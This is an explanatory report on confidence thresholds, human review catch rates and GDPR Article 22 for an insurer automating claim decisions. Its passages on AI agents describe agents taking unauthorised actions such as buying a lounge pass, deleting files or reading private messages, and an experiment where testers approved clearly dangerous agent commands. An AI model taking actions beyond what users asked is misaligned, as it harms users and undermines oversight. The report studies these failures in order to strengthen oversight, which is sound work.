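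That can still be hard to establish near 0.96. A hundred claims with a true probability of 0.96 contain about four errors, too few to reliably tell 0.96 from 0.93. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which it says is impossible in practice. The insurer can use the rule to find a starting point, but should then compare a few thresholds on past claims, as in the table.

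### How well language models' scores work

Sun and colleagues tested how many usable thresholds different scores offer. They gave nine language models two-answer questions from three public datasets: general yes/no questions, questions on whether one sentence follows from another, and biomedical questions. They excluded two model-dataset pairs because of malformed output, leaving 25.

The models' stated confidence had between 1 and 13 distinct levels, with a median of six. In the median model-task pair, 58% of the cases shared the most common level. GPT-4o-mini had only two levels on the sentence task, so an officer could choose to automate all cases, only those with the higher level, or none.

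When the prompt asked for confidence to three decimal places, ranking got worse in all six pairs that Sun and colleagues tried. They got more confidence levels, a median of 228, by asking ten narrower questions about each case and training a simple formula to combine the answers. This took ten requests per case and didn't reliably improve the trade-off between coverage and errors. The trade-off was better with plain stated confidence in 12 pairs and with the combined score in 10.

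With the two models that provided token probabilities, between 65% and 94% of the scores were above 0.99. A no-code form that accepts only two decimals can't separate 0.992 from 0.998. Rescaling spread the scores out. On a fixed grid of 200 thresholds, this raised the share of cases that GPT-4o-mini could automate with at most 5% errors from 0–5% to 63–75%. Rescaling didn't change the order of the cases, so a system that accepts exact thresholds would have gained nothing. The insurer's developers could get the same benefit by rescaling the score before it reaches the engine.

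Sun and colleagues also report that stated confidence "ranks cases surprisingly well", but their main ranking measure is how well the score separates cases where the correct answer is yes from cases where it is no. An accurate model does well on this measure even if it gives the same confidence to its right and wrong answers. The insurer needs the score to separate right recommendations from wrong ones, which Alves and Vermeersch measured.

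They tested several scores for the answers of one small language model with two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Of 10,705 test answers, 81% were correct. They then looked for the lowest threshold at which the automated answers would be at least 95% correct, and counted how many answers passed it:

| Source of the score | Calibration error | Ranking (AUC) | Automated at 95% accuracy | Same, on six new datasets |
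|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scorer reading internal values | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Trained scorer reading text (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Model as judge | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Stated confidence and the model judge had the lowest calibration errors in the table but were almost useless for automation. Most of their scores were close to the model's overall accuracy, much like the constant 0.92 in the insurer's example. Across all the answers, stated confidence took only eight distinct values and the judge's scores took 13.

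With the best scorer, the answers accepted at a threshold of 0.53 were 95% accurate. Its scores were too low, so an officer who set the threshold at 0.95 in the hope of 95% accuracy would have sent many correct answers to reviewers. At 0.53, 43% of the answers sent to review were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewers would have spent much more of their time on errors than if they had checked every answer.

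The share of answers that can be automated depends as much on the accuracy target as on the confidence score. A separate program built to return probabilities for yes/no questions could automate 57.3% of the answers at 90% accuracy but only 0.2% at 95%. An insurer that needs 95% accuracy would therefore learn little from a vendor's demonstration at 90%.

The comparison has several limits. About 98% of the test questions asked the model to find an answer in a given passage, and such answers are easier to mark than a decision on an insurance claim. The two trained scorers learned from about 75,000 marked answers from the same datasets, whereas the judge and the stated confidence had no such training. The judge was the same small model that wrote the answers, and a larger judge might do much better. On the few questions without a passage, the judge's AUC was slightly higher than the best scorer's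 (0.66 against 0.62), but the sample was too small to rank them. Both researchers work for Egen AI, a consulting company that sells AI services and funded the study, and their code isn't public.

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, by contrast, recommend using a model's stated confidence to decide which marks to automate. They had seven models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, judge whether each of about 22,800 student answers in science and chemistry met a requirement in the marking scheme. Stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement among five answers from the model and 0.235 for token probabilities.

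Alves and Vermeersch's results show that low calibration error alone wouldn't justify this recommendation. But among the larger models, using stated confidence also allowed the most cases to be automated at a 10% error rate on all three datasets. The models were up to 60 times larger than the one Alves and Vermeersch used, which may explain part of the difference. None of the three studies tested the largest commercial models, so the insurer can't tell from these studies how well its own model's stated confidence would work.

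Even the favourable results leave people to decide most cases. In the best runs, between 11% and 20% of cases could be marked automatically if no more than 5% of those marks could be wrong, and those runs all used one dataset of short answers. Of the scores from stated confidence and token probabilities, 86% were above 0.8, although the models got roughly a quarter of the marks wrong. A threshold of 0.80 would have let most of the errors through.

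### The same threshold can be too strict for an accurate model

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya had the opposite problem with their steel inspection program. It classified 268 of 270 test photographs correctly but sent 237 (88%) to people, including 235 it had classified correctly. They had set the threshold at 0.90 beforehand as a cautious choice, without searching for the best value.

| Confidence | Photographs | Wrong |
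|---|---|---|
| below 0.60 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.60 to below 0.90 | 223 | 0 |
| 0.90 or more | 33 | 0 |

Both errors scored below 0.60, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caught them and automated 256 photographs instead of 33. But such a threshold is easy to find after seeing the errors, and two errors are far too few to predict what the next one will score. Even above 0.90, where all 33 results were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from 89.4% to 100%, so the true error rate could be above 10%.

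The program also sent a photograph to a person if its two highest class values were less than 0.10 apart. Four photographs met this condition, but all of them already scored below 0.90, so the rule changed nothing. An insurer can check its own rules for such duplication by counting how many cases each rule catches that no other rule does.

Thresholds can also work well. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish scientific peer reviews written by a person, written by a person and polished by a language model, and written entirely by a language model. Its confidence averaged 0.91 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. With a threshold of 0.80, it handled 79% of the reviews automatically and got 94.7% of those right.

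The insurer can't copy a threshold from another company or product. A threshold of 0.80 worked well for peer reviews and would have failed for student answers, while 0.90 was so strict for steel that people had to check nearly everything.

### When the claims or the model change

A threshold that worked on last year's claims can fail on this year's. Suppose the insurer starts covering pets, and vets' invoices come to make up 100 of every 1,000 claims. The model scores them much like other claims, so 70 of the 100 pass the 0.90 threshold, but it gets 20% of those wrong because its training data included few such invoices. That adds 14 errors to the roughly 13 among the 630 other automated claims. The automated error rate rises from 2.0% to 3.8%, but the number of automated claims stays at 700, so someone monitoring only the length of the review queue would not notice the change.

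Alves and Vermeersch saw a similar effect when they applied their best scorer to six datasets it was not trained on. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the share of wrong answers among the automated ones rose from 5% to 12%. A new threshold could bring it back to 5%, but then only 20.7% of the answers qualified for automation instead of 62.1%. The language model answered fewer of these questions correctly (65% instead of 81%), and the scorer was also worse at ranking its answers.

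Duarte and colleagues tested their classifier on peer reviews written by language models not included in its training data. It detected 67% of the fully AI-written reviews, down from 91%, and 65% when the prompts were also new. In the steel study, blurring, brightening, darkening and adding noise to the photographs cut accuracy from 99% to 88% at the mildest setting and to 39% at the next. A threshold can catch the additional errors only if the program's confidence scores fall too.

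A small change in confidence scores can also stop a threshold from working. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recalibrated a model's confidence for harder maths problems and applied a threshold of 0.90. Before recalibration, the highest score was 0.900015, and the system accepted 73.0% of the answers without review. Afterwards, the highest score was 0.899516, and it accepted none. The top score fell by only 0.0005, but a large share of the answers had been just above the threshold.

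The insurer should therefore recheck the threshold after a new model version, a changed prompt, a recalibration, a new kind of claim or a new document format. The policy engine can help with some of these. If each record includes the model's version, a rule can send all recommendations from an untested version to reviewers. That could overwhelm the reviewers, so the insurer might instead run the new version on recent claims before release and compare its recommendations with the decisions already checked. Rules like this won't detect a gradual change in the claims.

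### Errors with high scores

The threshold can't catch errors that score above it. In the table, five errors remain even at 0.95, and they may share a cause. Dey and colleagues describe a model that assigns 0.8 confidence to every answer and gets 80% right. It gets the other 20% wrong because it confuses minutes with hours. The score is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who looked at the questions could predict which answers would be wrong.

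They express the limits of recalibration as a sum. A score's average squared error consists of:

noise in the outcomes + information that the score hides + error in the score's values

Recalibration can reduce only the last part. If the model in the example had given every answer a confidence of 0.9, changing this to 0.8 would lower the average squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 comes entirely from the hidden difference between questions that involve the confusion and questions that don't.

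The insurer's model might similarly read Swiss francs as euros. The invoice amounts are clearly printed, so the model recommends payment with a score of 0.98, and no sensible threshold would send the claims to a reviewer. A separate rule that holds every claim in a foreign currency would catch them all, but someone has to discover the pattern first by checking claims that the engine allowed.

Alves and Vermeersch therefore recommend that people review a share of the high-confidence answers to detect changes and collect data for retraining. The sample has to be random, because staff who check only claims that look odd will miss errors that look normal and can't calculate the automated error rate from what they find. Complaints can't replace this sample either, because customers rarely report that an insurer has overpaid them.

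The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose the insurer checks 5% of the 700 automated claims, or 35 claims. With a true error rate of 2%, the chance of finding no errors at all is 0.98³⁵, or 49%. If the error rate has doubled to 4%, the chance is still 24%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, the insurer would have to check 149 claims and find no errors:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 149

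It could combine several months of samples to reach this number, but it would then take several months to notice a change. It could also sample new products more heavily, as long as it corrects for this when calculating the overall rate. These figures apply only if the people who check the sample recognise every error.

Once the insurer has collected some errors, it can sort them by currency, document type, language and product. Dey and colleagues developed a statistical test for this, which checks whether errors are associated with features of the cases after recalibration. The test can find patterns only in the features it receives, so if the insurer's records don't include the currency, it won't reveal the problem with Swiss francs.

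### What a statistical guarantee adds

The insurer's table covers 1,000 past claims, and the next 1,000 could turn out worse by chance. The risk is greatest when the insurer chooses the threshold that looks best on a small sample. Alves and Vermeersch set a threshold for one of their text-based scorers to reach 97% accuracy, but it reached only 94.2% on answers they had not used to choose it, so the error rate was nearly twice what they intended.

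Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold with a safety margin for chance. It keeps the expected risk within a budget that the user sets (*CORA*, 2026). *CORA* applies the method to AI agents that operate phone apps, where the risk is the rate of harmful actions they carry out.

For the insurer, the risk could be the share of all claims that are both automated and wrong. Suppose its budget is 1.5%. In the method's basic form, the insurer takes n past claims with known correct answers and looks for the lowest threshold that satisfies

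(automated errors + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ 1.5%.

The added 1 treats the next claim as if it were certain to be an automated error. At a threshold of 0.90, the result is 15 ÷ 1,001, or just under 1.5%, so 0.90 passes. At 0.80, it is 35 ÷ 1,001, or 3.5%, which is too high. With only 50 past claims and no errors, the result would be 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, so the insurer couldn't automate any claims within its error budget. The formula works because raising the threshold never increases the number of automated errors.

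But the insurer may have meant a different error rate by 1.5%. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) distinguishes between the total risk from automated cases and the risk per automated case. At 0.90, the 14 errors are 1.4% of all claims but 2.0% of the automated ones. The gap widens as the share of claims automated falls. If the insurer automated only 100 claims and got 14 wrong, the errors would still be 1.4% of all claims but 14% of the automated ones. A compliance officer should ask which rate a vendor's guarantee covers.

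A guarantee about the automated claims alone needs a different method, because raising the threshold can increase their error rate as well as reduce it. One approach is to calculate an upper limit that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. With 14 errors in 700 automated claims, the observed rate is 2.0%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3.1%. Even at a threshold of 0.95, with five errors in 500 claims, the limit is about 2.1%. An insurer that wanted to be 95% confident of an error rate below 2% would have to reject all three thresholds in the table or check more past claims. *LEC* (2025) describes such methods as valid but often overly conservative, and proposes a method that controls the expected error rate instead, which allows more automation.

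All these calculations assume that past claims represent future ones. *CORA* lists changes in the mix of cases, and cases that depend on earlier ones, as additional difficulties. A guarantee calculated before the insurer covered pets is not reliable for vets' invoices. The insurer also has to know which past decisions were wrong. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) notes that the basic method works with a fixed set of past cases, whereas in fraud detection the results often arrive late and only for some cases. An insurer may not learn that a claim was fraudulent until a year after paying it, if at all.

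The guarantees are also averages. Alves and Vermeersch warn that an accuracy target for all cases doesn't apply to each answer, and that accuracy can differ between groups of people. The insurer's automated decisions could be wrong 2% of the time overall, but 1% of the time for claims in its main language and 11% for the tenth of claims in other languages. The insurer would have to check each large group separately, which requires many more past claims.

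A guarantee also doesn't ensure that enough reviewers are available. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* points out that the standard methods don't account for the review workload. Only the 0.95 threshold in the table would keep the insurer's observed automated error rate at or below 1%, and people would then have to review 500 of every 1,000 claims.

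## Whether human approval catches errors

The insurer's threshold table treated every claim sent to a reviewer as decided correctly. Reviewers accept some wrong recommendations, so the insurer also needs the catch rate, which is the share of the model's errors that a reviewer or approver corrects.

### How missed errors change the threshold

Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a month, in the same proportions as in that table. At a threshold of 0.90, the engine lets 7,000 recommendations through, 140 of them wrong, and holds 3,000 for reviewers, 660 of them wrong. At ten minutes each, the reviews take 500 hours, which is full-time work for three or four people. The final error rate depends on how many of the 660 errors they catch:

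| Catch rate | Errors that reviewers miss | All remaining errors | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 140 | 1.4% |
| 80% | 132 | 272 | 2.7% |
| 60% | 264 | 404 | 4.0% |
| 30% | 462 | 602 | 6.0% |
| 0% | 660 | 800 | 8.0% |

At a catch rate of 60%, 264 of the 404 remaining errors are ones a reviewer accepted. Reviewers can also overturn correct recommendations. If they overturned 5% of the 2,340 correct ones, they would add 117 errors and raise the final error rate to 5.2%.

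The catch rate also changes the best threshold. If an error costs w, a review costs c and reviewers catch a share k of the errors, then reviewing a claim with a probability p of being right saves k × (1 − p) × w on average. The review is worth its cost when

p < 1 − c ÷ (k × w)

If an error costs €200 and a review costs €8, the threshold is 0.96 when reviewers catch every error and 0.93 when they catch 60%. For the 1,000 claims in the threshold table, a threshold of 0.95 is slightly cheaper than 0.90 with perfect reviewers. With a 60% catch rate, 0.90 is cheaper, with a total of €10,480 compared with €11,000 at 0.95.

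So the worse the reviewers are at catching errors, the fewer claims the insurer should send them. The insurer could also give reviewers twenty minutes per claim instead of ten, which would cost another €24,000 a month. If that raised the catch rate from 60% to 80%, it would prevent 132 errors a month, worth €26,400, and just pay for itself.

The formula can't help with refusals, because the insurer's rule sends every refusal to an approver, whatever its score. If approvers catch few errors in these cases, the insurer is paying for a step that does little for customers. Green expects this of most human oversight.

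### A trial of three ways to approve

Besides testing the tool classifier, Yan ran a trial in August 2026 in which 113 people set their own rules for an AI agent. The participants lived in the US and didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, from sorting an inbox to getting to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

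Yan compared three designs. The first group approved or denied each action. For the second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven unauthorised ones, to the participant. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

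| | Approve everything | Model reviews first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unauthorised actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

After adjusting for the type and order of the actions, Yan found that people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with model review (3.2 to 25.8). The agent completed nearly all the required actions in every group, so blocking less did not get noticeably more work done.

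The rules themselves did little harm, because most only required the agent to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, the agent requested permission for 199 of the group's 245 unauthorised actions, and participants approved 133 of these requests (67%). The people who had to review every action approved only 40% of the same seven unauthorised actions. When the agent asked to read private messages, 12 of 34 people in that group agreed, compared with 17 of 23 who had set an "ask" rule.

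Part of this gap could come from who saw the requests. Anyone firmly opposed to an agent reading private messages could choose "never", which left the more relaxed participants to answer. But this can't explain the whole gap, because 148 of the 245 unauthorised actions (60%) went ahead, even counting those that were blocked automatically.

Haste doesn't explain it either, since the rule-setting group spent about nine seconds on each request and the group that approved everything spent about eight. Some participants seem to have changed their minds. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked everyone how an agent should handle similar situations. The rule-setting group later received 56 requests for actions they had said an agent should never take on its own initiative, and approved 24 of them. Yan's data can't show why. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

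All three of the insurer's rules end in "ask", and an "ask" rule is only as strict as the person who answers. If the insurer already knows that it will never pay into an account under a fraud investigation, it should write a deny rule so that the decision doesn't fall to a busy claims handler.

The trial has many limits. Yan worked alone, the participants had nothing to lose, and they were consumers deciding about trips and messages, whereas compliance staff set rules for other people's decisions. The four categories were also broad. An "allow" rule for spending would have covered the lounge pass as well as the airport ride the user had asked for, so "ask" may have been the sensible choice. A rule that set an amount, like the insurer's €5,000 limit, might have worked better.

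Yan also extended recruitment for the rule-setting group alone, so not all of its members were randomly assigned. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the gap was slightly larger (25.0 points), although only 16 of them had set rules. When Yan applied a stricter correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving everything remained statistically significant, but the difference from model review did not.

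### Experiments with wrong advice

In the same month, Anthropic published a larger experiment on human approval. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers rejected just six commands that the classifier allowed.

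Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the insurer's final error rate at a threshold of 0.90 would be 7.1%, barely below the 8.0% it would have with no reviewers. The best threshold would drop to about 0.71.

Anthropic used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. And reading a one-line command in the middle of another job is different from spending ten minutes on an insurance claim.

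Other recent experiments found much less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged tissue images before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The AI improved their work overall, but in about 7% of cases they gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the general public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public sample followed wrong advice 143 times (9.0%) and the cadets 20 times (3.9%). The cadets did not show a similar advantage in accepting correct advice.

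These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because they aren't catch rates. The pathology figure counts only people who had the right answer first and then abandoned it. It excludes people who would have been wrong anyway and people who never formed a view, such as an approver who approves a refusal without reading the claim.

A study of mammograms comes closer to the insurer's situation because the readers saw the suggestion as they made their decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.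 Both groups would have done far better on those mammograms without the suggestion, though a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be unusually bad.

Some errors are also invisible in a single case. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's unit for policy experiments, reports on a study in which about 1,400 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. A claims approver who sees one refusal at a time can also miss discrimination, because each refusal can look reasonable even if the model refuses customers with foreign names twice as often as others. The insurer would find that pattern only by comparing refusal rates across the whole log.

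Many experiments probably overstate automation bias among professionals doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews studies of AI systems that explain their output. Nine of these studies found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace for paid tasks and gave them tasks they knew little about. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fit their jobs, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker effects. Claims handlers are experts too, but an approver with 30 cases to clear in a morning may have as much reason to hurry as an online worker paid per task.

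### Approval in daily use

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are for harmless commands. To interpret an approval rate, the insurer also needs to know how many recommendations are wrong. In the threshold table, 66 of the 300 claims sent to reviewers at a threshold of 0.90 had a wrong recommendation, so perfect reviewers would accept 78%. If the insurer's reviewers accepted 97%, they would reject nine of the 300 claims and could catch at most nine of the 66 errors, or 14%. The insurer can calculate this upper limit from its log and a checked sample, without timing or observing reviewers.

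The settings programmers choose are harder to explain away. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped routinely approving actions and instead paid closer attention at moments they chose.

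In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. The study warns against reading repeated approval as a sign of growing trust.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval request gave too little information for a sensible decision, for example by showing a script's name but not what the script would do. Because the paper covers only reports of damage, its numbers don't measure how often approval prevents damage.

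Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have worked on different things.

Field evidence from courts shows partly the opposite problem. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky who received recommendations from a risk-assessment tool. The judges adjusted their decisions to the tool at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. If claims approvers also change over time, the catch rate in the first month of a pilot may be a poor predictor of the rate in the second year.

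### Whether the remedies work

Mitchell and colleagues propose that approvers record their own decision before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this order reduced over-reliance. This is the best supported of the remedies, but the approver has to decide each claim from scratch, so the model saves the insurer little time. The insurer could limit the procedure to refusals, where a missed error harms a customer who may not know to complain.

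Even then, people can abandon a correct answer, as some of the pathologists did. The software should therefore save the approver's first decision and send any disagreement with the model to a second person. If the first approver can switch to the model's answer after seeing it, the insurer loses part of the benefit of the independent judgement.

Planting test cases is the most direct way to measure the catch rate, though the evidence that it reduces missed errors is weaker. Anthropic's experiment used one planted command per tester and exposed a problem that could only be suspected from a 97% approval rate. If the insurer plants 50 wrong recommendations and its reviewers catch 30, the true catch rate is probably between about 46% and 74%. With 200 planted cases and 120 caught, the range narrows to 53–67%, but the cases take 33 hours to review.

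The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. Reviewers who catch a refusal with the wrong customer's name may still miss one based on a misread exclusion clause. The insurer could take real errors from its checked samples and change the names and dates. It also needs a rule that stops planted refusals from reaching the letter system, whatever the reviewer decides. Knowing that some cases are tests may keep reviewers alert, but none of these experiments measured that effect.

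Companies often ask approvers to give reasons, but this can lead approvers to miss more errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't. An approval form creates the same incentive to accept the AI's output if it lets people accept a refusal with one click but requires a paragraph to overturn it.

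The insurer could ask reviewers for equal work whether they approve or reject a decision, such as naming the contract clause that justifies it. This follows from Beck and colleagues' findings, although they didn't test it. They did test bonuses for good performance, which had no consistent effect. Attitudes mattered more, with people who were sceptical of AI finding more errors and being more accurate overall, so the insurer might hesitate to assign approvals to the staff who are most enthusiastic about the model.

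*Trusting the Tool* reports that a model's explanations can also increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when they make checking the answer much easier than working it out. An approver can check a refused claim in seconds if the exclusion clause appears next to the relevant line of the invoice, whereas a fluent paragraph on why the claim fails encourages the approver to agree without checking.

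In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 participants answered difficult questions with two possible answers and had access to a language model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for each answer, which improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. The insurer might still accept this trade-off for refusals, because wrongly refusing a valid claim does more harm than rechecking a sound refusal.

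In their other study, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones, so giving reviewers more time may not be enough. The insurer shouldn't assume that doubling its review time to twenty minutes will raise the catch rate to 80%. It could first test the longer review time with a few reviewers and planted cases.

Anthropic found that testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which gives some support for capping reviewers' workload. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, and the experiment didn't test a cap or a break. In the pathology study, time pressure didn't change how often automation bias occurred. A cap is easy to defend as decent treatment of staff, but its effect on errors is uncertain. The insurer's 3,000 monthly reviews come to 150 per working day, so a daily cap of 30 per reviewer would require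 five reviewers.

A company can also ask for fewer approvals. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that running an agent in a sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. The insurer could similarly pay small, well-documented claims automatically and keep human approval for refusals and large sums. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates different approval policies for agents and concludes that "fewer prompts help only if the prompts that remain are the ones that matter". The simulation assumes that each request makes the next approval more likely, and the policies rank differently depending on how strong this fatigue is assumed to be.

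Yan's trial was a small test with real people. The model-review group received ten requests instead of 18, including every unauthorised action. This group blocked slightly less than the people who had to approve every action, even though its requests were fewer and better chosen. The trial therefore didn't show that leaving out harmless cases helps by itself. A day of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to set in, so a benefit could still appear over weeks of real work.

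The content of approval requests may matter as much as their number. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests for a single action but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts. People may read plans more carefully, or they may disagree with plans more often than with routine commands. An insurer could have an approver review all the steps of an unusual claim at once, so that the agent's two payments of €3,000 appear side by side.

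In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for two sets of 41 student answers. Many went through every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks and on the kinds of answer the AI was known to misjudge. The workshops did not record whether this focus catches more errors. The insurer could support this focus by listing the model's known weaknesses, such as foreign currencies and blurred invoices, beside each claim.

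### When human review helps

Human review has improved results in real work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters look for candidates to contact about a vacancy. Recruiters could start with a list recommended by an AI system or search the database themselves. The recruiters' own lists were fairer than the AI's, measured by the balance between equally qualified men and women. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates.

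The comparison wasn't randomised, because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly by how hard a job seemed. Kaya also works for Jobindex. The good result may be because the recruiters did more than an approver would. They added their own candidates to those the AI had found, as well as accepting or rejecting its recommendations.

The wider evidence fits this. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either. Experience also helped the radiologists, though even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee doctors,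 those further along in their training were much less likely to follow a wrong estimate, but the group was too small to measure the difference reliably.

So the insurer should send people the claims where they know something the model doesn't. A handler who phones the repair firm about a storm-damaged roof gets new information, while one who only reads the same form and invoice as the model has little to add beyond agreeing with it. To identify the claims where people can help, the insurer would need the same records of past reviews that learning to defer relies on.

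That advantage can also disappear. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic study of people supervising a language model and found that participants' own knowledge had probably contributed to the good results. They expect this contribution to shrink as models improve. The insurer would have to measure the catch rate again after each new version of its model, using planted errors of the kind that version makes.

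## Whether a configured approval step meets a legal duty

The law may require the insurer to have approvers even if they catch few of the model's errors. Data protection laws in the EU, the UK and California restrict decisions that software makes about people without real human involvement, and the EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. An officer can configure a hold on every refusal in minutes, but whether it satisfies these laws depends mostly on what the approver does with the claim.

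### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court described this as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if the person affected never objects.

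A refused claim affects what the customer is owed under a contract, so it almost certainly has a legal effect. The insurer can comply by making sure a person takes a real part in each refusal. Otherwise it needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorises it, or the customer has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, customers must still be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. The CJEU requires any national law that authorises automated decisions to include the same rights.

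The contract exception is narrower than it sounds because, under EU guidance, it depends on whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. An insurer that already pays approvers to check refusals could hardly claim that no such method exists.

Article 22 doesn't define how much a person has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated, so regulators have tried to. In 2019 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. Under that guidance, reviewers must not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh and interpret it, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If an approver at the insurer signs whatever the model recommends, the refusal is still solely automated.

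### When the score is already the decision

The CJEU's judgment is better known as SCHUFA, after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights. SCHUFA also argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions.

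The court disagreed, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's protection, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at it.

Much depends on the word "strongly", for which the judgment sets no percentage. The CJEU relied on the German court's account of the facts, in which banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A lender that often approved loans despite low scores might get a different ruling.

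If the insurer buys a fraud score from another company and refuses nearly every claim that scores badly, the supplier may be making decisions under Article 22, even though a claims handler signs each refusal. The insurer's own confidence score is less of a problem because it estimates whether the model's recommendation is right, not how the customer will behave. The recommendation to refuse is closer to SCHUFA's score.

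The judgment doesn't settle how far it applies within a single company. An approver who follows the model in almost all cases is arguably in the same position as the bank. But the court was closing a gap between separate companies, and no such gap exists when the insurer both runs the model and decides the claim. Given this uncertainty, the insurer is safer if it can show how its approvers reached their decisions.

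### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

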